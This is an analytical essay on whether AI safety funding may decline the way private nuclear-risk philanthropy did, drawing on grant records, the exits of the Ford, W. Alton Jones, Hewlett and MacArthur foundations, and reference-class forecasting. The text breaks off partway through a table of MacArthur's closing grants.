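# Whether AI safety funding will fade as nuclear risk funding did

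## What the comparison claims and how to test it

AI safety funding is the money that donors, governments and AI companies spend to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, tests for dangerous abilities, and work on law and policy. Donor funding has grown quickly and depends on a few sources. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

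Nuclear risk reduction is work to prevent nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, or the theft of nuclear material. Building and maintaining weapons falls outside it. Private money for this work grew in the 1980s, shrank after the Cold War, partly recovered, and shrank again when its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation of Chicago, left in the early 2020s. That history suggests a forecast for AI safety, and the forecast rests on an argument with four steps:

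1. In the early 1980s fear of nuclear war rose, and foundations responded with money.
2. The Cold War ended, and the fear subsided.
3. Funders left, although thousands of weapons remained.
4. AI safety funding also depends on concern about a severe danger, so it may leave in the same way if the concern passes before the danger does.

### The dates behind the argument

President Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981, and its talk of fighting a nuclear war stirred this fear and provoked a mass movement for a "freeze", a halt by both superpowers to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in the decade's disarmament efforts, places the movement's likely peak on 12 June 1982, when about a million people gathered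 in New York's Central Park. New foundation money followed, including a Carnegie Corporation of New York programme called "Avoiding Nuclear War", which began in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation set up its own peace and security programme in 1984 to draw new people into what its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* describes as an underfunded field.

Some of the funding also came before the public concern. *Give Peace a Grant*, a critical account from the conservative donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, counts about $7 million that the Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent between 1974 and 1982 to build up anti-nuclear groups. Concern and funding reinforced each other, which complicates the first step because a donor who leaves may weaken the public concern that would have brought in the next donor.

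The thaw came through two treaties and the breakup of the Soviet Union. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads by 2001. In 1985 the United States had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union about 10,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. The Soviet Union broke up a few months after START was signed.

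The departure of funders fits these dates only loosely. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) repeats a count by a former MacArthur vice president: 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. So 20 of the 50 departures came by 1988, while the Soviet Union still existed. The count covers foundations, not dollars, and a few large programmes can outweigh many small ones. Still, it suggests that easing tension or loss of interest was enough to start the decline. A forecast for AI should therefore not assume that funding will fall only after a dramatic event that appears to end the danger.

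The world held about 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and nearly 16,000 in 2015, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. A defender of the funders can fairly argue that this cut of more than three quarters reduced the danger and that it was sensible to withdraw some money in response, though the argument is stronger for the 1990s than for the 2020s. MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, and von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the global stockpile has probably grown by a few hundred warheads in the past three years as China expands its arsenal.

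### Three streams of money

Donors, governments and companies buy different things, and a fall in one stream tells little about the others.

Nuclear donors mostly funded ideas and contacts. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Coefficient Giving's survey of the field, put spending by the major US foundations at roughly $30 million a year. Most of it went to policy research and graduate education, with some for advocacy and "track II" diplomacy (meetings between policy analysts and current or former officials of different states). Governments paid for operations: inspectors, secure storage and the dismantling of missiles. The clearest case is Cooperative Threat Reduction, which the US began in 1991 to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons of mass destruction. Benedict (2004), who then directed MacArthur's peace and security programme, credited policy researchers with the concept and compared about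 $2 million in grants with a government programme of nearly $8 billion, a ratio of 1 to 4,000. Benedict had an interest in showing that grants pay off, and nobody can prove that Congress would not have acted anyway. But the example shows how a small amount of private funding can matter far beyond its size. It also shows private and public funding moving in opposite directions, since the government programme started as foundations were leaving.

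Private money has sometimes paid for operations, though such projects are the exception. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, helped move highly enriched uranium out of research laboratories in the former Yugoslavia.

AI safety also gets money from companies, a source with no close counterpart in nuclear risk funding. States owned the bombs, but in 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Companies spend their safety money on staff and computing to train, test and monitor their own models. Outsiders have trouble counting this spending because the same test may serve both safety and product quality. A company may keep spending on safety long after a foundation would have moved on, because customers or regulators demand it, or it may cut the spending when a competitor gets ahead.

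Donors fund independent research, training and policy work in AI safety, much as they did in the nuclear field. Governments fund regulators and AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test or study advanced systems. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, points to the American and British institutes and to the EU's AI Office. It expected the AI Office to become, on 2 August 2026, the first regulator with binding authority over the most advanced AI.

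### What counts as a fade

From here on, "fade" means that inflation-adjusted annual spending falls to half its peak or less and stays there for at least five years. The test applies to each funding stream separately.

The definition adjusts for inflation because a budget frozen in dollars would otherwise look stable, even though it loses half its value in about 23 years at 3 per cent inflation. The five-year condition is there because grants are unevenly timed. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and one month that large can make the following year look like a collapse. The fall must also be deep and lasting, because some decline after a peak is almost automatic when the peak is the highest year.

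With looser wording, someone who expects a fade could point to one bad year or one famous departure, and someone who expects funding to last could count grants that have changed their purpose but kept their label. *Foundations in Security*, Pasic's review of grantmaking for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, describes how this happened in the nuclear field after the Cold War, when foundations stretched "security" to include the environment, human rights and economic development. One analyst had found that grants for peace and security fell while total foundation giving rose. Pasic could not establish whether money for the newer kinds of security had made up for the fall, because the answer depended on how security was defined. "AI safety" could be stretched in the same way to include ordinary cybersecurity or the effects of AI on jobs, so a fair test should fix its scope at the start and keep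 it.

The threshold has drawbacks. It would exclude a lasting fall of 45 per cent, even though a fall that size would do serious damage. No one can confirm a fade until five years after it begins. And because the field has grown so fast, a fade could still leave funding above its earlier level. If Coefficient Giving's commitments peaked at $1 billion in 2026 and then halved, they would still exceed the 2025 figure.

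### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to inform a forecast. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) introduced the method of using one in *Intuitive Prediction*. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information even when it is scant, and neglect the distributional information they have.

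*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example of the effect from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. When then asked about comparable teams, one member, an expert in curriculum development, recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on regardless and needed eight more years.

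Kahneman and Tversky's procedure has five steps. The forecaster chooses a class, works out the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Practitioners, mainly in construction, later shortened the procedure. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) has the forecaster identify a class, compare the project with the class's outcomes, and then adjust.

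Whether AI safety funding fades is a yes-or-no outcome, so the forecast starts from the share of fields in the reference class whose funding faded. It then moves up or down to account for known differences between AI safety and those fields. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that projects too different to compare in dollars can often be compared in percentages. Defining fade as a share of peak spending puts the nuclear field, which Benedict estimated at about $40 million a year around 2000, on the same scale as the much larger AI field.

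The problem is the reference class. Flyvbjerg asks for one broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and adds that precedents are hardest to find for unfamiliar technologies. The nuclear record is a single case. One fade in one case gives a naive rate of 100 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and gives (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67 per cent. That estimate rules out very little, because its 95 per cent range runs from about 16 to 99 per cent.

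Even this estimate gives the nuclear case too much weight, since people cite it precisely because its funding declined. If a case is cited only when its funding faded, we were certain to observe a fade whatever the true rate, so the observation is no evidence about that rate. The Laplace estimate then returns to 50 per cent, its value when there is no evidence. The remedy is to collect other fields by a rule that ignores how they ended, so that fields that kept their funding are included. This widens the class and makes its members less alike, a trade-off Kahneman and Tversky recognised when they considered whether to compare a book with others by the same author or with others of the same general type.

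AI also differs from nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero note that it is general-purpose, that companies lead its development, that it is spread over many firms and countries, and that it has not yet caused mass deaths. Because AI keeps advancing and reaches into ordinary life, there is no obvious moment when the danger seems over, which favours lasting concern. But concern about catastrophe from AI still rests largely on forecasts, which people may tire of, whereas nuclear fear had Hiroshima and Nagasaki behind it.

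The two fields are not fully independent either. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that joined a $10.2 million consortium for nuclear risk in 2025, also funds AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projects that Longview will give $350 million to AI safety in 2026, though the bulletin's figures are often best guesses. A donor to both fields can cut funding for one because the other looks more urgent.

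Given these objections, the nuclear record can't be used to estimate a rate, but it can still show how a field loses its funding. Each part of that process is something to look for in AI safety.

### The conditions to test

Of the five conditions that matter, perceived danger came first, because it brought the money in. Persbo and Seyle use a term from pandemic policy, the "panic-neglect" cycle, to describe the habit of overrating vivid threats and discounting slow ones. If nuclear funders responded more to public concern than to the actual danger, surveys of public concern about AI should give some warning if AI safety funding is going to fade.

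Measurable progress is harder to interpret, because funders can be driven away either by seeing it or by failing to see it. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 made nuclear risk look smaller. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) reports that, decades later, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations left the field for lack of measurable progress towards their policy goals. A funder of AI safety might likewise conclude that the problem is nearly solved, or that grants make no difference to it.

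Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest one or few sources. The higher it is, the more money a single funder's decision can remove. When the W. Alton Jones Foundation left nuclear risk work in 2000, the field lost $10 million to $12 million of its estimated $40 million a year, between a quarter and a third of its funding.

Institutionalisation means establishing an activity in laws, treaties, permanent agencies, endowments or regular budgets, so that it no longer depends on people's current interest in it. It is the main reason to expect government funding to outlast donor funding, though legislatures can repeal laws and cut budgets.

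Whether a fade in funding can be reversed depends on how much expertise the field has kept. Benedict wrote in 2004 that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had finally brought public attention back to security policy, when the field seemed short of leadership and new ideas.

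## Grant records: private money for nuclear risk since the 1970s

No comprehensive count of private nuclear grants seems to exist for the years before 2008. The evidence for earlier decades consists of a few funders' own totals and two studies of the 1990s. These sources all define the field differently.

### Growth in the 1980s and retreat in the 1990s

Private funding for work on nuclear risk was small at first. In 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security, most of it for centres at a few leading universities. The MacArthur Foundation later gave $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, or about $19 million a year, under Ruth Adams, the first director of its peace programme. Some of that money supported anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars who worked on peace in general, so less than the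 full $133 million went to nuclear risk.

Later totals for MacArthur, the field's largest funder, allow a rough estimate of how its giving changed. Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, puts MacArthur's global security grants since 1984 at about $550 million. Subtracting the first $133 million, and the roughly $100 million the foundation reports for 2015 to 2020, leaves about $317 million for the 23 or so years in between. That is just under $14 million a year, a fall of more than a quarter before inflation and more than half after it (measured, here and below, by US consumer prices). The estimate covers one foundation and compares averages. It also assumes that all three totals use the same definition of security, which they may not.

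The main evidence for the field as a whole is the survey that Pasic cited for the fall in peace and security grants after the Cold War. Mary Lord, a long-time analyst of international grantmaking, surveyed foundations with programmes in peace, security and international relations. Her category is much wider than nuclear risk, so the survey indicates the direction of nuclear funding but not its amount.

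Foundations were still interested in the rest of the world. The report that carried Lord's survey also covered international giving in general, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Abroad* (1998) describes its main findings. Large grantmakers' international grants rose from $508.2 million in 1990 to $679.4 million in 1994, or 18 per cent after inflation, although the sample of foundations also grew. Grants to groups working in Eastern and Central Europe and the former Soviet Union grew sixfold. Over the same four years, money for international research by American scholars fell by 23 per cent, to $52.2 million. Nuclear funders mainly paid for research, so nuclear specialists probably lost funding while foundations had more to give.

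According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Is Foundation Grantmaking Biased*, the sociologist Sada Aksartova found that 212 foundations gave $193 million in peace grants to 549 recipients from 1988 to 1996, less than 1 per cent of all foundation giving in those years. That averages about $21 million a year, barely more than MacArthur alone had been giving under Adams. Either her definition of a peace grant was much narrower than MacArthur's or her source, a published index of grants, missed many peace grants.

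Aksartova gives a single total for the nine years, which cannot show a decline, but also breaks the money down by funder. MacArthur, Ford, the Carnegie Corporation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supplied 68.3 per cent of it. All but Carnegie later closed their programmes. Social movements and grassroots groups received only 13.3 per cent, so the fading of the freeze movement would have had little effect on the total.

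W. Alton Jones also left the field in 2000, and the John Merck Fund, a much smaller donor, closed its disarmament programme in 2001 to spend more on the environment. The programme had made 482 grants since 1987, according to the fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*. They totalled $16.5 million, or about $1.1 million a year.

In the same year, CNN founder Ted Turner pledged $250 million to create the Nuclear Threat Initiative (Callahan 2018, *You Never Give Me Your Money*). The pledge was larger than everything Aksartova had found from 212 foundations over nine years. Counts of foundation grants leave out gifts from individuals, so they miss most of this money. Coefficient Giving put the Initiative's annual budget at $17 million to $18 million in 2015 and noted that foundations were not its main source of funds. The Initiative also works on biological and chemical weapons, and a pledge takes years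 to pay out, but grant databases will still understate the recovery after 2001.

### What the counts since 2008 include

The first systematic count was *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009*, by the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations. It covers 91 foundations, which made about 2,000 grants worth $257.2 million over the two years. The category closest to nuclear risk, "controlling and eliminating weaponry", is mainly nuclear and received $40.1 million in 2008 and $35.5 million in 2009. MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker devoted to nuclear weapons, gave 55 per cent of that money.

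The compilers counted each grant in the year a foundation authorised it, even if the foundation paid it out in another year. They left out money from governments and individual donors, as well as what foundations spent on their own programmes. That spending was growing, because several newer foundations preferred to run projects themselves.

The fall between 2008 and 2009 was entirely due to the timing of MacArthur's grants. The foundation authorised several large multi-year commitments in 2008, and its weaponry grants dropped from $11.5 million to $4.4 million the next year. The other foundations together increased theirs from $28.6 million to $31.1 million.

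The Peace and Security Funders Group concluded that giving for peace and security had grown over the previous decade, while nuclear work had lost ground to other causes. Some donors entered the nuclear field as others left. The Hewlett Foundation began a nuclear programme in 2008, which Callahan says gave as much as $5 million a year until it ended in 2014. Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, set up a fund in 2009 that worked on nuclear proliferation. Ford announced that same year that it would end its international security programme, and its final grants raised the 2009 total.

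The Peace and Security Funders Group later published a regular index with the Foundation Center, a collector of grant data that became part of Candid in 2019. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016) counts 125 grants for nuclear issues in 2013, worth $29.8 million. The compilers added a grant's full value to every category it served, which inflates the nuclear total. But the total probably also misses some nuclear work, because they had to put most of the 2,000 grants in categories labelled "other", often because the funder's description was too vague.

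Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) lists 203 nuclear grants worth $48.1 million for 2017. In October 2020, Longley reported a 2018 figure of $37 million, almost a quarter lower, but many foundations had probably not yet reported their grants. The total for all peace and security work also fell, from $435.4 million in 2017 to about $240 million in 2018. Carnegie, MacArthur and Hewlett gave nearly 40 per cent of the 2018 total, or about $95 million, up from $85 million the year before. If the data were complete, the other foundations would have cut their giving by more than half in a single year, which seems less likely, although some of them do make very large, irregular grants.

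An average over several years is less affected by this problem. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) used the association's data from 2014 to 2020 to put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Her $47 million estimate is probably the best single figure available for funding before MacArthur left.

### The fall to 2021

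A question on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, gives a more dramatic series. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals for 2016 to 2021 and cites the Peace and Security Funding Map, the online database that goes with the index, as their source. The table shows these totals beside the published counts, with Longley's figure for 2018.

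| Year | Published count | Manifold's list | In 2021 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $40.1m | – | $50m |
| 2009 | $35.5m | – | $45m |
| 2013 | $29.8m | – | $35m |
| 2016 | – | $45.9m | $52m |
| 2017 | $48.1m | $72.9m | $53m or $81m |
| 2018 | $37m | $83.7m | $40m or $90m |
| 2019 | – | $49.8m | $53m |
| 2020 | – | $33.5m | $35m |
| 2021 | – | $27.2m | $27m |

Funding fell by 68 per cent between its 2018 peak and 2021 ((83.7 − 27.2) ÷ 83.7), and by 41 per cent between 2016 and 2021. After adjusting for inflation, the declines are 70 and 48 per cent. The two declines differ only because they are measured from different starting years.

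Multi-year grants can inflate the totals for the years in which they start. MacArthur's final nuclear project was worth $30 million over three years. If a funder recorded such a project entirely in its first year while the rest of the field gave a steady $30 million a year, the database would show $60 million in the first year and $30 million in each of the next two. Funding would appear to fall by half, although grantees had $40 million to spend each year. The distortion is most extreme for endowments, such as the permanent fund that Ford gave Cornell University $500,000 to set up in 1978, which counts in one year but pays for work in every later one.

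If 2017 and 2018 contain several grants of this kind, the 68 per cent figure overstates the fall in the money available to organisations. Starting from 2016 avoids the peak, but 2016 may have been an unusually low year for new commitments. Three-year averages reduce the problem. In 2021 dollars, the average fell 48 per cent, from $74 million a year in 2016–2018 to $38 million a year in 2019–2021.

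Late reporting distorts the recent end of the series, and averaging does not remove the problem. The Manifold question describes 2025 as three years away, so it dates from 2022, when many foundations would not yet have reported their 2021 grants. In June 2022 Toma searched the same database and found 106 nuclear grants for the previous two years, whereas the published count for 2017 alone is 203. MacArthur's exit cannot explain the low figure for 2021, because the foundation announced it only in June 2021 and expected to keep giving about $10 million a year until 2023. The missing reports make both the 68 and the 41 per cent figures too large, by an unknown amount.

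The two sets of figures also disagree about the peak. Manifold's total is about 50% higher than the published count for 2017 and more than double the one for 2018. The published counts fall between those years, while Manifold's total rises. Other estimates for 2018 are $51.9 million and $81 million. The simplest explanation is that people read a live database at different dates as late reports came in. On that view, the $37 million is an early reading, the $51.9 million is a later one, and the $81 million and $83.7 million are close to complete.

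A second possibility, which matters more for a record of private money, is that the higher figures include government grants. The online database has a switch for these grants, and whoever compiled the figures may have left it on. The links in Toma's paper turn it on for one view and off for another.

The arithmetic gives this some support. Toma's average of $47 million over seven years comes to about $329 million. Manifold's figures for 2016 to 2020 add up to $286 million, which leaves only about $22 million a year for 2014 and 2015. That is well below the $29.8 million counted for 2013, at a time when MacArthur was enlarging its nuclear programme. So the higher figures probably include something that Toma's average leaves out. It seems safe to say that new commitments fell after 2018, but a fall of 68 per cent is at the top of the plausible range.

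### After MacArthur

Toma expected Longview Philanthropy's planned grants of about $10 million a year to replace most of the $15 million a year that nuclear security would lose when MacArthur left. She projected a gap of about $5 million after 2023 and total funding of about $42 million, assuming that every other funder would stay at its usual level. If the low totals for 2020 and 2021 are even roughly right, some of those funders had already cut back.

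The newest source of money is the $10.2 million Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Longview joined in 2025. Its first round of grants drew nearly 500 applications, more than twice the number of nuclear grants in the published count for 2017. That round awarded $5.4 million, about a third of what MacArthur used to give in a year. Applying takes little effort, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how much good work lacks money, but it suggests that many organisations were looking for a new funder. Adding the consortium's money to Longview's planned $10 million a year could count some of it twice.

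### One decline or two

People who raise money for this work tend to describe one long decline in funding. Callahan quotes Stephen Del Rosso, a director at Carnegie, on a "retraction of funding" over 20 years, and Inside Philanthropy's *Where's David Rockefeller When We Need Him?* traces the trend back to the end of the Cold War. Both accounts rely on Del Rosso, so they are not independent. They also cover peace and security work in general, and Callahan reports a marked increase in funding for that wider field, to $351 million in 2015.

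The figures for nuclear risk fit two declines with a partial recovery between them better than one long decline. Turner's money arrived in 2001, and Hewlett and Skoll followed later in the decade. Published counts from two editions of the same index rise by about half after inflation between 2013 and 2017. But the recovery was weak. The field had $40 million a year around 2000, worth $63 million in 2021 dollars, which is more than any published count since. An organisation that operated throughout the period could reasonably have experienced it as one long decline.

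The first decline may have been a fade if only foundation grants are counted, but probably not if Ted Turner's money is included. To count as a fade, funding had to fall to half its peak or less and stay there for five years. Nobody measured the peak, but about $29 million a year remained after W. Alton Jones left, so funding in the late 1980s would have to have reached at least $58 million in 2000 dollars, or about $40 million in 1988 dollars. That is possible, since MacArthur alone was giving $19 million a year to a broader set of causes. However, the Turner-funded Nuclear Threat Initiative began spending soon after 2001, which makes it less likely that total funding stayed low for five years.

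The second decline can be tested more directly. On Manifold's figures, half the 2018 peak is $45 million in 2021 dollars. Funding was below that threshold in 2020 and 2021, and the decline counts as a fade only if funding stayed below it through 2024. Toma's projected $42 million is below the threshold, which inflation had raised to about $52 million by 2024. If the published count for 2017 is used as the peak instead, the 2024 threshold is only about $31 million, and $42 million is well above it. Whether the decline was a fade therefore depends on which count of 2017 and 2018 is right, and on complete totals for 2022 to 2024.

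## Why foundations left the nuclear field

Ford, W. Alton Jones and MacArthur, three of the largest peace funders of the 1990s, all stopped funding nuclear work, as did Hewlett, which entered the field later. Their reasons matter for forecasting AI safety funding because some could arise in any field, while others are specific to the history of nuclear weapons. The reasons are hard to establish because foundations answer mainly to their own boards, which leaves a public record made up largely of their own statements and complaints from grantees who lost money.

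### Ford and W. Alton Jones

Ford's exit is the least documented of the four. Onderco reports that Ford and W. Alton Jones both withdrew because they saw, as early as the 1990s, few chances for charitable money to change nuclear policy. But Ford did not announce the end of its international security programme until 2009, so if disappointment was the cause, the foundation took years to act on it.

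A gradual change of interests may better explain why foundations left. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Chris Wing* (2023), Wing, a former Ford employee, criticises past disarmament work for focusing too narrowly on subjects such as proliferation and stresses the links between domestic and international politics. That resembles the broader idea of "security" that many foundations adopted after the Cold War, though one person's view does not establish why Ford left. Ford also did not rule out a return. Its president, Darren Walker, told Callahan in 2018 that he expected to make more grants for peace and security because the global order was changing.

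The W. Alton Jones Foundation of Charlottesville, Virginia, one of the main American supporters of anti-nuclear research and activism, stopped funding nuclear work because it closed. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Leading the Charge*, a critical profile, put its endowment at $323 million and its grants at $20 million a year, all for two programmes, "Sustainable World" and "Secure World". In September 2001 the foundation announced that it would dissolve and divide its endowment, by then $400 million, among three new foundations run by the founder's descendants.

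The family gave no reason. *Lost foundation*, an article in the local newspaper The Hook, reports that employees learned of the decision on the day of the press release. Their severance terms included a confidentiality clause, but some guessed anonymously that the family thought the staff had too much control, or that the siblings wanted to fund different things. An unnamed source gave the paper details that fit both guesses. One new foundation would pay for housing for the rural poor, and another would give its trustees more control over grants. A former employee had heard that the third might continue funding work on the environment and nuclear disarmament.

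This account competes with Onderco's. George Perkovich, who ran the Jones nuclear programme in the 1990s, recalls in the Wilson Center's *Interview with George Perkovich* (2023) that the family members on the board wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. He used to tell them that they might not win but would not want to live in a world where nobody tried. A board that accepted this argument would not have left the field merely because policy was slow to change. The board may have lost its enthusiasm by 2001, but in that case it could have closed only the nuclear programme. Instead it broke up the whole foundation, including a prominent environmental programme, which suggests that the cause lay with the family.

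The announcement also indicates that the foundation probably left nuclear work after 2000, the year some accounts give. When the Jones foundation closed, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lost its third-largest funder, which had given it $300,000 over the previous two years.

The endowment survived. American law requires foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so the three successors still had to spend roughly $20 million a year between them, but they did not have to spend any of it on nuclear risk.

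### Hewlett's limited programme

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation entered the nuclear field because it saw an opportunity. In 2007 four former senior American officials, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. Barack Obama, who had taken an interest in the subject as a senator, won the presidency the following year. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation based on 35 interviews and 720 grant reports, counts 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, or about $3.5 million a year.

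The evaluators credited Hewlett with several achievements. Its money helped the Ploughshares Fund coordinate the campaign for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, although many of those involved did not know Hewlett was paying. It also supported the writing of a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors and helped build expertise in Turkey and Brazil.

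The programme looked much weaker when judged against its own goals. Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets, many of which depended on the US Senate, NATO or China. It kept American ratification of a treaty banning all nuclear tests as a target even after the political opportunity had passed. Yet Hewlett's own staff judged that over 80 per cent of grants had met their targets. ORS Impact doubted how candid the underlying reports were, because a grantee that admitted failure might lose its funding. Neither the grant ratings nor progress on the policy targets measured whether nuclear war had become less likely.

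Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president, gave Callahan two reasons for leaving. The programme had always been temporary, and the foundation thought its money could do much more good in cybersecurity, where it was giving $10 million a year by 2018, nearly three times its average spending on nuclear security. Onderco instead cites a lack of measurable progress. The explanations are compatible, because a donor comparing two causes has to judge what its money is achieving in each. ORS Impact's evaluation appeared in March 2015, after the last grants, so it can't have prompted the decision, but Hewlett had carried out two earlier reviews while the programme was running.

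Hewlett set no end date when it started the programme, and it extended the programme in 2011. It evidently planned its exit, but other nuclear funders did not know the plan. They had worked closely with its staff for years, and they told ORS Impact that the exit was abrupt and opaque and that they had felt blindsided.

### MacArthur's Big Bet

MacArthur's exit was the largest, and the foundation published far more about its exit than the others did about theirs. Julia Stasch, who became president in 2014, inherited 18 programmes and concentrated the foundation's money on a few "Big Bets", large efforts to achieve transformative change within a limited time. MacArthur eventually paid out $1.05 billion through the four bets, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Climate received $458.7 million, criminal justice $323.1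 million, anti-corruption and related work in Nigeria $139.5 million, and nuclear risk $130.2 million.

The board endorsed the nuclear bet in December 2015. Its final aim was to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. The strategy reached that aim through a chain of steps:

1. Grants would produce policy ideas, keep officials and experts from rival countries talking, and strengthen the organisations in the field.
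2. That work would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, rules and habits that restrain states with nuclear technology, by 2025.
3. A stable regime would allow governments to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

MacArthur could pay for the first step. The second and third depended on governments, above all those of the United States and Russia.

The strategy was less than a year old when Donald Trump, who had promised to abandon agreements it relied on, won the 2016 election. In 2017 the board moved more money into defending the regime. But it left the approaches and expected outcomes largely unchanged, although grantees could now hope to do little more than limit the damage. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million.

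ORS Impact, which had evaluated Hewlett's programme, also carried out the MacArthur Foundation's 2020 evaluation. It sorted results into three kinds: palliative (slowing a decline), stabilising (maintaining the status quo) and transformative (changing the direction). The evaluators found mostly palliative progress on the regime. Grantees had kept diplomatic channels open and presented ideas to senior congressional staff, but they had little influence on the White House. Grantees had also contributed to several national decisions on nuclear materials, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American funding for research into submarine reactors that do not need highly enriched uranium.

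Meanwhile, the United States had left the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Talks on a worldwide ban on producing weapons material had stalled. The evaluators concluded that the regime was considerably weaker than when the strategy began. They saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the 2025 and 2030 goals.

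They added, however, that a route to the 2025 goal might open if the international situation improved and MacArthur changed its strategy and its mix of grants. They also pointed to promising work, such as defending the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and developing rules for new types of reactor. These findings supported a new strategy at least as well as an exit. In its summary, the MacArthur Foundation describes the report as one of several things the board considered and warns against reading it as a verdict on the whole field.

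### The dispute over MacArthur's reasons

MacArthur reviewed its nuclear programme in late 2020 and emailed grantees in February 2021 to say it would leave the field, four months before the announcement date Toma gives. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who managed the programme, said they saw no clear way to reach the strategy's goals in the time allowed. The foundation has also stressed that it designed all its Big Bets to be temporary.

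Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had received large MacArthur grants, objected that this explained only why one strategy should end, since the foundation could have replaced it with a better one. Instead it gave up nuclear funding altogether and, Rohlfing said, never explained why. In her account, a new president had reviewed the foundation's priorities, the board's knowledge of nuclear issues had faded as public interest declined after the Cold War, and the head of the nuclear programme had left for another foundation. By mid-2020, she believed, nobody remained at MacArthur to argue for the work, and the foundation preferred climate and social justice.

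Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst whose work MacArthur had also supported, made a similar complaint in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, blaming changing fashions and new leadership. He thought MacArthur had applied the wrong test, because a year without nuclear war is a success for nuclear grantmaking, even though nothing visible happens. But most years would pass without a nuclear war whatever foundations did, so a donor who accepted this standard could never discover that its grants were useless.

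Parts of Rohlfing's account are correct. John Palfrey succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left to run the Ploughshares Fund in 2020. But MacArthur was also winding down the climate and criminal justice bets, which weakens the claim that it simply preferred those causes. The nuclear programme differed mainly in ending first, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges that it ended earlier than planned.

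Palfrey later told Inside Philanthropy that "if we don't end programs, we won't be able to change with the times". He also expected the foundation to work on peace and security again, with a different strategy. This is a reason for ending programmes in general. Rohlfing's criticism still stands on a narrower point, because Palfrey's reason does not explain why MacArthur closed this programme without a successor when, by its own account, the problem was getting worse.

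MacArthur's choice of goal made a poor result likely from the start. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, noted that experts had been trying to end production of weapons material since the 1960s, and doubted that anyone could expect a breakthrough within five to ten years. If MacArthur had set out to keep experts and officials talking through a bad period, the same evaluation would have been good news.

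### The closing grants

MacArthur did not leave abruptly. It set aside about $30 million for a three-year "capstone", of which nearly $26 million went to four purposes:

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
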